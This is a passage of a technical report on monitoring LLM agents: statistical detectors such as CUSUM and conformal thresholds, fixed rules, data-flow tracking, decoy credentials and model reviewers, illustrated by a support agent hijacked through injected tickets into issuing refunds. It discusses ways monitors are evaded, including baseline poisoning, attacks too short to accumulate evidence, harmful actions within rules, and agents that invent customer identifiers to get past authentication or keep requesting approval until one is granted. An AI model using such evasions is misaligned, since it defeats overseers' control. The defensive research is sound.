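In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few companies used the many anomaly detectors based on machine learning that researchers had published. They gave several reasons specific to network intrusion detection. Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them. An error does far more harm than a bad book recommendation. A detector may flag traffic as unusual without showing what that means for the network's operators. Normal traffic varies enormously, researchers lack realistic public data for testing, and attackers adapt to the detectors they face.

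The objection about errors applies fully to agents, because the base-rate arithmetic doesn't depend on the kind of system. The objection is stronger when software acts on alerts without a person checking them.

Analysts can now judge more easily whether unusual behaviour is harmful. Network packets give them little idea of why somebody sent the traffic, but an agent's trace contains the request, the tool calls and their arguments in readable form. How much this helps depends on which features the detector uses, because an analyst can check an alert that reads "refund confirmation sent to an address that appears only in the ticket" but learns little from a score of 2.82 for the hotel's session.

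Variety is a smaller problem for an agent with one job than it was for network traffic, but for a general assistant it is at least as large. Sommer and Paxson recommended choosing a narrow task and a specific threat, which suits the support agent. Their point about similarity is also still partly true. A detector trained on labelled injections recognises attacks similar to known ones, and the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues moved to a new benchmark performed no better than chance.

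The objection about testing is the most relevant today. Axelsson had already noticed a version of the problem in tests sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors, but false alarms did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. Most tests on agents today use synthetic traces or benchmark tasks, which can be similarly uniform.

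### Adding up evidence over time

Some attacks are easier to see across many sessions than in any one of them. Suppose customers write to the shop for spare parts, such as a new kettle lid, and 2% of these sessions normally end in a refund. Then somebody posts an injection online that tricks the agent into refunding the whole kettle, and other people copy it. Each stolen refund looks like a legitimate one, but the share of sessions that end in a refund rises to 10%.

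The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting factory output, detects such changes. Let *x*ₜ be the observation from session *t*, *f*₀(*x*ₜ) its probability under the baseline and *f*₁(*x*ₜ) its probability after the change. Starting from *S*₀ = 0, software computes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log(*f*₁(*x*ₜ)/*f*₀(*x*ₜ)))

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ reaches a threshold *h*. With natural logarithms, a refund adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.609, and a session without a refund subtracts 0.085, since ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would hide a later attack. A single refund raises *S* to 1.609, and 19 sessions without a refund bring it back to zero. With *h* = 5, three refunds in a row reach only 4.83, so an alarm takes at least four refunds close together.

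After the change, *S* rises by an average of 0.10 × 1.609 − 0.90 × 0.085 = 0.084 per session. The alarm therefore takes about 5/0.084, or 59, sessions, during which about five customers would steal a refund. This approximation ignores that *S* usually overshoots the threshold and that the floor at zero raises *S* slightly, but these two effects nearly cancel here.

The average rise of 0.084 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily observations distinguish the new behaviour from the old. The delay is inversely proportional to this divergence. Before the change, *S* falls by an average of 0.051 per session, but chance clusters of refunds still cause false alarms. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when a model can stop reasoning, gives the standard guarantee that the mean time to a false alarm is at least *γ*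 observations if the observations are independent and the threshold is ln *γ*.

| Threshold *h* | Approximate delay after the change | Guaranteed mean time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 sessions | 20 sessions |
| 5 | 59 sessions | 148 sessions |
| 8 | 95 sessions | 2,981 sessions |
| 10 | 119 sessions | 22,026 sessions |

Doubling the threshold from 5 to 10 doubles the delay but squares the guaranteed mean time to a false alarm. The actual mean time is longer than the guarantee. With these numbers and *h* = 5, it is roughly 5,000 sessions. If 500 customers a day ask for spare parts, the shop would get a false alarm about every ten days and detect the real change in about three hours.

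Among rules with the same mean time to a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay, provided that *f*₀ and *f*₁ are correct and the observations are independent. *Many Steps into One* (2026) traces this result to Lorden in 1971 and Moustakides in 1986. It also discusses changes smaller than the designer expected. If the thieves in the spare-parts example keep refunds at 4%, *S* still falls on average, because it rises only when the share exceeds about 5%. *Many Steps into One* disputes an earlier proof that the delay in such cases is infinite. A chance cluster of refunds will eventually trigger the alarm, but the thieves could take a lot of money first. The shop could run several sums side by side, each designed for a different increase, but this would cause more false alarms.

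### When sessions depend on each other

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that one harmless refund doesn't make another more likely, but one damaged delivery van can lead to a dozen complaints in an afternoon. Suppose customers tend to open two tickets about the same problem, so refunds arrive in pairs but still make up 2% of sessions. With *h* = 5, two pairs close together would be enough for an alarm, and false alarms would come about once every 700 sessions instead of once every 5,000. CUSUM can still detect real changes in dependent data, but the shop would have to set its threshold using real sessions in their original order.

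Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains that dependence is normal for language models because users adapt to earlier answers, tools feed results back into later prompts, and providers update the model. Xie recommends treating interactions as one evolving process and asking whether its behaviour has changed. The paper is a position paper without experiments, so it supports the choice of method but doesn't show how well any monitor works.

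Thresholds can also fail because the calibration data and the live data use different sample sizes. The share of the support agent's sessions that end in a refund has a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points over a full day, but 4.6 points in a batch of 100 sessions. If an engineer set the limit at three full-day standard deviations and applied it to batches of 100, about three quarters of normal batches would raise an alarm. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) found this kind of error in a simulation of 17 agents in a financial company. A common calibration method, which compares two halves of the baseline data, flagged about 90% of the normal agents in the highest risk tier. The false flags disappeared when the calibration used the same statistic as the live test.

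### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods set a threshold without assuming a distribution of scores. The shop collects *n* harmless sessions, scores them and sets the threshold at one of the highest scores. If the next harmless session is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 sessions is equally probable, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank. With 1,999 calibration sessions and the threshold at the highest score, the next harmless session has at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding it, which is the 0.05% rate the shop needs. Fewer sessions could not guarantee that rate.

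That guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have collected, and an unlucky set could give a worse threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter guarantee. The shop chooses a false-positive limit *α* and an acceptable probability *δ* that the calibration will fail to meet it. It then needs at least ln *δ*/ln(1 − *α*) harmless calibration sessions, which is 5,990 for a limit of 0.05% and a 5% risk of failure.

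Neither version guarantees any detections. If the hotel's twelve refunds are in the calibration data, the threshold will be at least 2.82, just below the hijacked session's 2.91. One slightly stranger harmless session in that data would push the threshold above 2.91, and the hijacked session would be missed. An attack hidden among the 1,999 calibration sessions would have the same effect.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

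An agent's session unfolds step by step, and a detector is most useful if it can raise an alert before the last step. But checking after every step gives chance more opportunities to cause a false alarm. Anytime-valid methods limit the probability of a false alarm at any point in the run, however long it lasts. One such method tracks the ratio

*M*ₜ = *P*(first *t* steps | attack) / *P*(first *t* steps | harmless).

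The ratio *M* starts at 1, and in a harmless session its expected value stays at 1 however many steps follow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that *M* ever reaches 1/*α* in such a session is at most *α*. The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the session being harmless. If the bets are fair, the gambler has at most one chance in 2,000 of ever multiplying the stake by 2,000.

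Suppose 40% of hijacked sessions jump straight from the ticket to a refund, compared with 0.2% of harmless ones. The first refund then multiplies *M* by 200. If a second refund follows directly in 30% of hijacked sessions but only 0.5% of harmless ones, it multiplies *M* by another 60, bringing it to 12,000. This exceeds the limit of 2,000, so software could raise the alert before the second refund goes through, but the first would already have gone out. Given the shop's base rate of 1 to 1,999, an *M* of 2,000 means roughly even odds of a real attack.

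The false-alarm guarantee survives if the shop misjudges what attacks look like, although *M* will grow more slowly, but it fails if the shop misjudges harmless behaviour. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a model learned from data is never exactly right, so a long enough comparison with the real system is almost certain to trigger an alarm. It proposes comparing the system with a set of plausible models and raising an alarm only when none of them fits. The shop could, for example, accept any refund share between 28% and 32%, so that a harmless difference of half a percentage point would not eventually trigger an alarm.

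Sadhuka and colleagues built a system to detect agents that are heading for a wrong answer. They can't observe the two probabilities in the ratio directly, so they estimate the ratio with a simple classifier at each step and set the threshold from calibration runs. On six datasets, their method caught more failing runs than a plain threshold did, and earlier.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared that method with a single conformal threshold and got a less favourable result. On mathematics problems, the threshold raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the solution, although the sequential method caught more of the wrong solutions. The version that relied on Ville's inequality also exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one of the two models tested, probably because the inequality applies to the true ratio and the monitor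 had only an estimate. The quality of the underlying score mattered more than the statistical method. With a verifier trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all harmful text in one dataset, but with a general-purpose safety model they caught less than 80% in another.

### Judging unfinished traces

Several studies from 2026 measure how well monitors can assess a run before it ends. For *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) built traces in which every step uses a legitimate tool in a plausible way, but the agent gradually leaves its assigned task. They tried nine measures of single steps with three models each, and the best combination reached an AUROC of only 0.73. A monitor that compared the whole trace so far with the user's request reached F1 scores above 93% with the two larger models they tried. These results support looking beyond single steps, but the researchers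 built the traces around the same three kinds of deviation that their monitor measures.

To stop a run in time, a monitor also has to notice the step at which the run goes wrong. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gave language models complete synthetic traces of agents that made dangerous mistakes without an attacker, such as sending private notes to the wrong person. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged an F1 score of 80.3 when it only had to judge whether a trace was dangerous. When it also had to find the dangerous steps, to within three steps, and name the broad type of mistake, its score was 45.9.

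*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on recorded runs of real agents from four benchmarks to predict which runs would eventually fail, then set a conformal threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. The network gave warnings on 56% to 93% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark. Older log-based detectors sometimes caught as many, but mostly just before the run ended, when a warning was of little use. Training the network to look further ahead produced earlier warnings but made it miss more failures on some benchmarks.

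*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a betting method that produces rules a person can read, such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails". Each time a rule fires, the evidence for stopping the run grows. On software repairs by a small model, the method saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of delivered repairs that were correct from 18.3% to 21.6%, but it also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. These percentages are consistent with a test in which the monitor stopped 6 of only 44 successful runs, so the true rate of wrongly stopped runs could easily be half or double the reported one. The method's guarantees have computer-checked proofs, but the proofs assume exchangeability, which rules out a systematic change between the calibration runs and later ones.

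In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) applied CUSUM to the surprise at each step of an agent's run, using 2,823 live runs, 770 of them with real tools. When a monitor calibrated on healthy runs of one model was applied to a different model doing matched tasks, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.53. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89. An organisation whose provider replaces the model overnight could see a similar surge in false alarms.

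Dubey also ran simulations, which gave better results than the live runs. On telemetry generated by the study, the monitor caught 71% of failures with 4.4% false alarms. In one comparison on live runs, it caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Dubey had also assumed in the simulation that a model reviewer would catch 90% of the failures it examined. A real one caught 55%, which cut the expected benefit of adding the reviewer by nearly half.

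CUSUM needs time to accumulate evidence. When Dubey's runs continued for at least nine steps after the failure began, the cumulative monitor detected 40 percentage points more failures than a simple measure with no memory of earlier surprise. With three steps or fewer, the difference was 9 points. On an outside benchmark, where 61% of failures ended the run within three steps, the monitor caught only 4.8% at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. An injection that steals a refund from the support agent also finishes within a few steps, so CUSUM has almost no evidence to accumulate within one session. It would work better across sessions, as in the spare-parts example.

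A similar limit applies to detecting hallucinations in generated text. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures how many tokens a model produces between the start of a hallucination and the detector's alarm. Under the study's assumptions, no detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could average a delay below about 1.3 tokens. A trained version of CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases it caught, and a simpler detector took 31.

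Of these studies, Dubey's live runs come closest to field evidence, but they are still research tasks, and Dubey deliberately introduced failures into many of them. Most of the studies concern agents that fail, and failing agents often repeat themselves or receive error messages. A hijacked agent may complete the attacker's task without any errors, so these detection rates could greatly overstate how many attacks would be caught.

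### Combining weak signals

Likelihood ratios also show why security teams correlate alerts from different sources. Suppose the shop has three weak signals: a repeated lookup, an unusually long session and an email unlike earlier ones. Each appears in 60% of attacked sessions and 5% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 12. Alerting on any one of these signals alone would produce 3 correct alerts and about 500 false ones on the quiet day, a precision of 0.6%. If the signals are independent within each group of sessions, all three together have a ratio of 12³ = 1,728. Alerting only when all three appear would produce about 1.1 correct alerts and 1.2 false ones a day, a precision of 46%, but would catch only 22% of attacks. The shop can choose a less strict threshold by adding up the logarithms of the ratios, including those for absent signals.

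The improvement disappears if the false alarms have a common cause, because the signals are then not independent evidence of an attack. Suppose the order database is slow in 1% of harmless sessions, and that this makes the agent repeat its lookup, take longer and write an unusual apology. Each signal could still appear in 5% of harmless sessions overall, but all three would appear together in at least 100 harmless sessions a day. Precision would fall from 46% to about 1%.

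Detectors can also miss the same failures. Dubey compared the cumulative monitor with the memoryless one on 1,002 runs with deliberate failures. The cumulative monitor caught 645 and the memoryless one 429. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 204 of the same failures, but they both missed 300. Both monitors read the same telemetry, and neither could easily detect corrupted data that left the agent's behaviour unchanged. A model reviewer's errors were more complementary. It caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted context, all of which the cumulative monitor caught.

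Signals from separate records are more useful than several measurements of one trace. A slow database can lengthen a session and change the wording of an email, but it can't change the address to which the agent sends a refund confirmation.

Several alerts can also share a cause because they come from the same attack. Suppose 1% of harmless sessions include an email to an address that isn't on the order, often because a customer has changed jobs or wants a partner copied in. That produces about 100 weak alerts a day, too many to investigate individually. But if four tickets from unrelated customers lead to emails to the same outside address, job changes are unlikely to be the reason. Grouping alerts by destination would bring those four sessions together, even if each had a low score and the injections had no wording in common.

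## Fixed rules that hold whatever the agent does

Each of those four emails to one outside address looked harmless alone, and software could connect them only after the agent had sent them. The shop could instead let its agent send email only to the verified account that opened the ticket. Software would check the recipient before each email goes out and would block all four.

An engineer can write a fixed rule before the agent handles its first ticket, without needing examples of earlier attacks or records of past sessions.

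A fixed rule is a function *R*(*h*, *a*) that takes the trace so far, *h*, and the next tool call, *a*, and returns either "allow" or "refuse". It contains no probabilities, so variation between runs doesn't weaken it. The ten-step job has 59,049 possible traces. If one of the three choices at each step is to send an email, 58,025 of those traces contain at least one email. The same comparison of two addresses covers all 58,025, including those nobody has recorded.

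### What rules can restrict

The simplest rules list the tools and destinations an agent may use. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four levels of checking on 13 simulated tasks. The weakest was a list of permitted tools. Simple argument checks also examined values such as recipients and file paths. Hardened checks were harder to fool with disguised values, such as an address that resembles a permitted one. Task-bound rules allowed only what the user's request called for and kept confidential data from leaving. The table shows how many of 33 working attack variants each level would let through, and how often attackers succeeded against two small open models.

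| Check | Variants let through | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5-billion-parameter model | Attacks that succeeded, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 66% | 86% |
| Permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound rules | 1 | 1% | 8% |

With the task-bound rules in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, so the improvement came from the rules blocking calls rather than from better judgement by the models. Simple and hardened checks did about equally well, probably because the models didn't try to disguise the arguments in their calls. In a simulation where the attacker did disguise them, simple checks failed in 85% of campaigns and hardened checks in 31%.

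A refused call doesn't prove that anyone is attacking. Without checks, the smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of the runs with no attack. The task-bound rules stopped those calls, and the share of completed tasks rose from 50% to 71%.

Limits on amount and rate bound the damage from permitted calls. The shop can cap the refunds on each order at the price paid, and it can cap the number of refunds per day. The support agent's refunds average 3,000 a day with a standard deviation of about 46, so a daily limit of 3,200 would rarely block legitimate refunds and would hold thieves to about 200 extra refunds on an average day. But an attacker could deliberately use up the allowance and leave honest customers without refunds, so the shop would also want a limit for each customer account.

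Requests for human approval need a limit too. If a reviewer has a small chance of missing each bad request, an agent that keeps asking will eventually get one approved. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, which used assumed error rates for the reviewer, a hijacked agent with no other check on it carried out a severe action in every run. When software limited the agent to one request per run, it did so in 17% of runs.

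### Where a value came from

Some calls use a permitted tool and a permitted amount but are wrong only because of where a value came from. Data-flow tracking labels each piece of data, for example as trusted or untrusted, and passes the label on to anything that software or a model derives from that data. A rule can then refuse an email whose recipient depends on untrusted text. Agent-Sentry trained a classifier on similar information about origins, whereas a fixed rule needs no training.

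Any word a language model reads may influence any word it writes, so the cautious solution is to give its output the label of the least trusted text in its input. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes this as sound but possibly too conservative. It would be too conservative for the support agent, because everything the agent does after reading a ticket would count as untrusted, and a strict rule would block every reply and refund. One remedy is to work out which messages influenced an answer and regenerate it from those alone.

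*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that separates the plan from the data. One model writes the plan as a program, using only the trusted request. A second model, which has no tools, can read a support ticket and extract an order number, but nothing in the ticket can add a step to the program. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

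The first model has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, found that people therefore had to document the format of every tool's results in advance. Requests from the shop's customers are also untrusted, so the program would have to start from the shop's own instructions and include a branch for each kind of complaint.

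### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a password or access key that no legitimate task uses, so the rule is that nobody may use it. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that a decoy can expose a break-in that nobody noticed, because an alert goes off when the thief tries the stolen key. An invented customer in the support agent's database could serve the same purpose.

False alarms should be rare, though a backup program might read the invented customer's record. Suppose 5% of attacked sessions open the record, and one harmless session in 100,000 does. The likelihood ratio is then 5,000, so with the shop's base odds of 1 to 1,999, an alert has about a 71% chance of being a real attack. That is far better than any detector in the earlier examples at that base rate, but 19 out of 20 attacks would raise no alert.

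Attackers also learn to recognise decoys. A decoy cloud key made from a template, with a default region and a generic user name, looks wrong to someone who has seen the company's real keys, and attackers can tune automatic scanners to detect the difference.

### Checking a rule as the trace unfolds

Checking a rule about the order of actions requires a record of earlier actions in the session. Runtime verification checks each step of a program against a formal rule as the program runs. Proving beforehand that the program can never break the rule is impractical for a language model, because its reasoning is opaque. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that software can still check the model's observable behaviour.

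Suppose the shop's agent may refund an order only after looking it up, and only if the order belongs to the ticket's author. The monitor starts each session with an empty list *L* of eligible orders and does the following:

1. When the agent looks up an order, the monitor adds it to *L* if the database shows that it belongs to the author.
2. When the agent proposes a refund, the monitor allows it only if the order is in *L* and the total refunded would not exceed the price paid.
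3. After any other call, the monitor leaves *L* unchanged.

In the kettle session, the lookup adds the order to *L* and the refund goes through. The hijacked session goes straight from the ticket to two refunds. *L* is empty, so the monitor blocks the first refund before any money moves. The transition table scored the hotel with twelve faulty kettles almost as high as this theft, but the monitor allows all twelve of its refunds.

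Some requirements can't be violated at any particular step. For example, "every customer eventually gets a reply" can still be met as long as the session continues. Adding a deadline, such as a reply within ten steps, turns it into a rule that software can check with a countdown.

People can't write such rules in advance for a general-purpose assistant, because it has no single job. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system built at Google, has a language model write a policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so its input normally contains no text from an attacker. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to read the list of invoices first, then permits a payment only to Acme and only for an amount on the list.

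Sapien converts the policy into an automaton, a set of states with permitted steps between them. If a search could belong to either of two subtasks, Sapien keeps both possibilities open until a later call rules one out. It refuses any call that no remaining possibility permits and tells the agent why. A model, not a person, writes these rules, but the agent can't change them after the task begins.

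### Estimating the chance of a breach

Probabilistic monitors try to intervene before an agent reaches a forbidden state. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), people define the forbidden state, and software learns from recorded traces how often each state leads to each of the others. The software then computes the probability that the run will never reach the forbidden state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

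The support agent's transition table can be used to calculate the probability that a session will break a rule, such as one forbidding a refund before any lookup. Suppose the agent has sent an email without looking up the order. Its next action is a refund with probability 0.030 or another email with probability 0.030. Otherwise, it looks up the order or the session ends, and the rule can no longer be broken. The probability *u* of an eventual breach therefore satisfies *u* = 0.030 + 0.030*u*, which gives about 3.1%. At the start of a session, the first action is a refund with probability 0.002 or an email with probability 0.098, so the probability of a breach is 0.002 + 0.098 × 0.031, or about 0.5%.

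A monitor that requires a 98% chance of safety would interrupt all 980 daily sessions in which the agent emails the customer straight after reading the ticket, though only about 30 of them would have led to a breach. Refusing the refund itself would stop the same 30 breaches without interrupting the other 950 sessions.

Prediction is more useful when refusing the last step would come too late, as with a car that can no longer brake in time. In driving simulations, ProbGuard gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds in advance with a threshold of 30%. It raised no false alarms on safe runs at that threshold, but at 50% it raised them on 75% of safe runs.

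Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. Without monitoring, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. Halting the robot whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.6% but also cut completed runs to 10.4%. Warning the model and letting it plan again instead left 14.1% of runs unsafe and 47.7% complete. The researchers learned the probabilities from only 30 traces per task, although their analysis requires at least 530 for a full guarantee in this setting. The forbidden state is fixed, but the learned probabilities are a baseline that can go out of date.

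It can also be uncertain whether a rule's condition is met, such as whether an email contains personal data. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes bounds on the probability of a violation. The study found that an ordinary rule engine, which discards the probabilities, often blocked too much useful work or let too many violations through.

### Attacks stopped, tasks lost and time added

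*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, when a household robot is about to pour a liquid, software checks whether the target can safely get wet, and stops the robot if it can't. Progent restricts which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. This report takes Progent's results from a summary in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). Toolathlon is a benchmark of long tasks in applications such as GitHub and Notion.

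| System and test | Harm, without → with rules | Tasks completed | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | Hazardous tasks carried out: up to 79%, depending on the hazard → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% of safe tasks | About 1 ms per check |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Successful attacks: 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% | Not given |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | Attacks possible: 100% → 5–7% | 1–5 fewer out of 97 | 43–100 s to write the policy, under 1 ms per check |
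| Sapien, Toolathlon | Attacks possible: 100% → 35% | Within 4% of the unrestricted agent | 148 s to write the policy, 15–45 ms per check |

The harm figures aren't comparable between systems. Tiffany and colleagues assumed the attacker fully controlled the agent, and asked whether any sequence of calls the policy permitted would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a stricter test than counting how often a real model obeys an injection. AgentSpec based its rules on descriptions of the hazards in the test, so its 0% is a result for hazards that had already been described.

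An agent doesn't always find another way to finish its task after a refusal. On Toolathlon, Sapien's agents resolved 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made an allowed call after only 31% of refusals, often because the task required the refused call.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found much greater drawbacks in simulated airline and retail customer service. The checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The agents also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Many violations involved invented customer identifiers that got the agent past the authentication step.

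These results are weak evidence against fixed rules, because the checker was a language model with the company's policy in its prompt. The software also carried out the agent's last proposal after three rejections. A fixed rule could block the agent's proposals until the identifier appeared in something the customer wrote.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They considered runtime monitoring the most mature enforcement method, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. They gave the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main findings, most of which rest on one or two studies.

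### How attackers can move a baseline

The main argument for fixed rules is that anyone who can influence the data a baseline learns from can move the baseline. Customers write the tickets, so outsiders affect every session in the shop's records. Enough strange sessions would make strange behaviour look normal against the baseline, but they wouldn't change the rule about email recipients. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) distinguishes this kind of attack, called poisoning, from evasion, in which the attacker gets past a detector without corrupting its training data.

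How far a baseline moves depends on the attacker's share of the data. Suppose software keeps a running average *m* of some quantity and rejects any record more than *r* above it. Honest records average *h*, and the attacker supplies a share *ν* of the accepted records, all of them at the limit. The average then settles where *m* = (1 − *ν*)*h* + *ν*(*m* + *r*), so

*m* − *h* = *rν*/(1 − *ν*).

An attacker who controls 1% of the records moves the average by about 1% of *r*. Controlling half of them moves it by *r*, and controlling 80% moves it by 4*r*. A baseline that pools the support agent's 10,000 daily sessions is therefore hard to move. A baseline for a rare kind of ticket is much easier to move, because one person could write most of those tickets. Alerts for new behaviour are even easier to defeat, since a single planted session can be enough to disable one.

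*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested gradual poisoning of detectors that kept learning from sensor signals. The number of planted records grew in proportion to the deviation the attacker wanted to hide. Once that deviation passed a certain size, every attempt caused an alert, either on the planted records or on clean records the researchers had set aside.

This supports keeping a frozen reference, an old baseline that new data can't change. Sharif's draft standard uses a similar 90-day reference, but it gives only partial protection because it still moves every few months. Requiring a person to approve each update gives them a chance to notice a shift before it takes effect. But the shop has to replace a frozen reference whenever the agent legitimately changes, and a busy engineer may approve a poisoned update along with the real improvements.

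Robust statistics limit the effect of extreme records. The median, for example, stays within the range of the honest values as long as attackers supply fewer than half the records. Software can also discard outliers before learning, but *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) found that attackers who plan to avoid detection can get past existing filters. It proposes a filter that takes the model's uncertainty into account. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) recommends either lowering the alert threshold or running two different detectors in parallel, so the attacker has to poison both. Lowering the threshold too far causes more false alarms.

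Attackers can still influence rules. If a rule permits email only to the address on a customer's account, an attacker who can change that address can get around it. In Sapien, a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks on a web page lets the author of that page determine part of the policy. Anyone with permission to edit the rules can also remove one.

### What rules leave open

People can forbid only what they have foreseen, and the same is true of language models that write rules. When a model wrote AgentSpec's rules for a coding agent, the rules caught 87% of risky programs. They missed some because they protected only the sensitive files named in the model's examples. Another rule banned a household robot from pouring anything, even water on a houseplant. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language, and only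 25–34% of the translations had the right meaning.

Harmful actions can also stay within the rules. A thief could open a ticket about somebody else's order, and an agent that writes only to the ticket's author would send the thief the details. Singh and Srinivasa write that "destination authorization is not payload authorization". The monitor with the list *L* checks who owns an order, and extending that check to emails would close this gap, but it would not stop a customer who falsely claims that a kettle arrived broken. In the experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, attacks still got past the task-bound rules on only one task, through a permitted report with false contents. More than 80% of the attacks that Sapien's policies let through also depended on the meaning of text or data.

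Strict rules remove some of the flexibility that companies use agents for. The support agent would refuse a customer who wants a partner copied in on a reply, though the customer could forward the email. A limit of one refund per ticket would turn the hotel away, but a limit of one per order would not. A better rule can often avoid the problem, but finding one takes work, and the shop may learn that it needs one only after refusing honest customers.

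For the support agent, rules work better than baselines when software can detect harm by checking a field, such as a recipient, an order number or an amount, against a trusted record. Refunds and emails are hard to undo, so it is better to block a harmful one than to raise an alert afterwards. Baselines are more useful for undeserved refunds that satisfy every rule, because a rise in their number can show up across many sessions. Baselines can also help people find new rules. For example, if no harmless session in a month has sent a refund to a different payment card, a person can decide whether to forbid such refunds.

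The division is less clear for the assistant that deletes 5,000 customer records. If the employee asked it to delete accounts closed before 2020, a policy written for that task can check each record's closing date. If the employee only asked it to tidy up the database, the policy must either allow the deletion or prevent the assistant from doing much tidying.

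## Language models as detectors

Suppose an employee asks a system to tidy up a database, and it deletes 5,000 customer records. Whether the deletion serves the request depends on what the employee wanted and what the records contain. A transition table includes neither, and a fixed rule works only if someone has already reduced the question to a field that software can check. A model reviewer, which is a language model that judges the actions or telemetry of another system, can read the request, look at some of the records and make that judgment. The deletion probably serves the request if the records are duplicates, but not if they belong to active customers.

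Comparing an action with the task's purpose works even for tools and fields that are new to the reviewer. This probably explains why only the language model kept working when Abbasi and colleagues switched benchmarks.

Companies use model reviewers for three jobs, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

| Job | What the model reads | When it judges | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
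| Sorting alerts | Telemetry surrounding another detector's alert | After the event | Whether the hotel's twelve refunds need an analyst |
| Reviewing actions | A proposed tool call, the task and the policy | Before the call runs | Whether a question about a delivery date justifies a refund |
| Reading reasoning | The text in which the agent works out what to do | During the run or soon after it | Whether the agent planned a refund because hidden text told it to |

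### Sorting alerts

Human analysts make many mistakes too. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced analysts recognise about 85–90% of real attacks among the alerts they investigate and correctly dismiss 70–80% of the false alarms.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 100 alerts from one collection of network traffic and 35 from another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96% of the first set and 89% of the second correctly, compared with 75% and 51% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. On the second set, both models caught four of the five attacks, but GPT-4o mini scored lower because it treated 16 of the 30 false alarms as real, while Claude mistook only 3.

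Those tests are small. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, used 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario, 225 of them related to the attack. They replayed the recorded telemetry through a log-analysis system. The model could search the records surrounding each alert before dismissing it or passing it to an analyst. They compared five ways of organising the investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

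The simplest method, a single pass with up to three searches, did best, but it still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Many errors followed searches that found nothing. Another method chose each search based on the previous results. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when it retrieved no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search succeeded. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing.

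Asking the model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. In one method, self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, which corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong.

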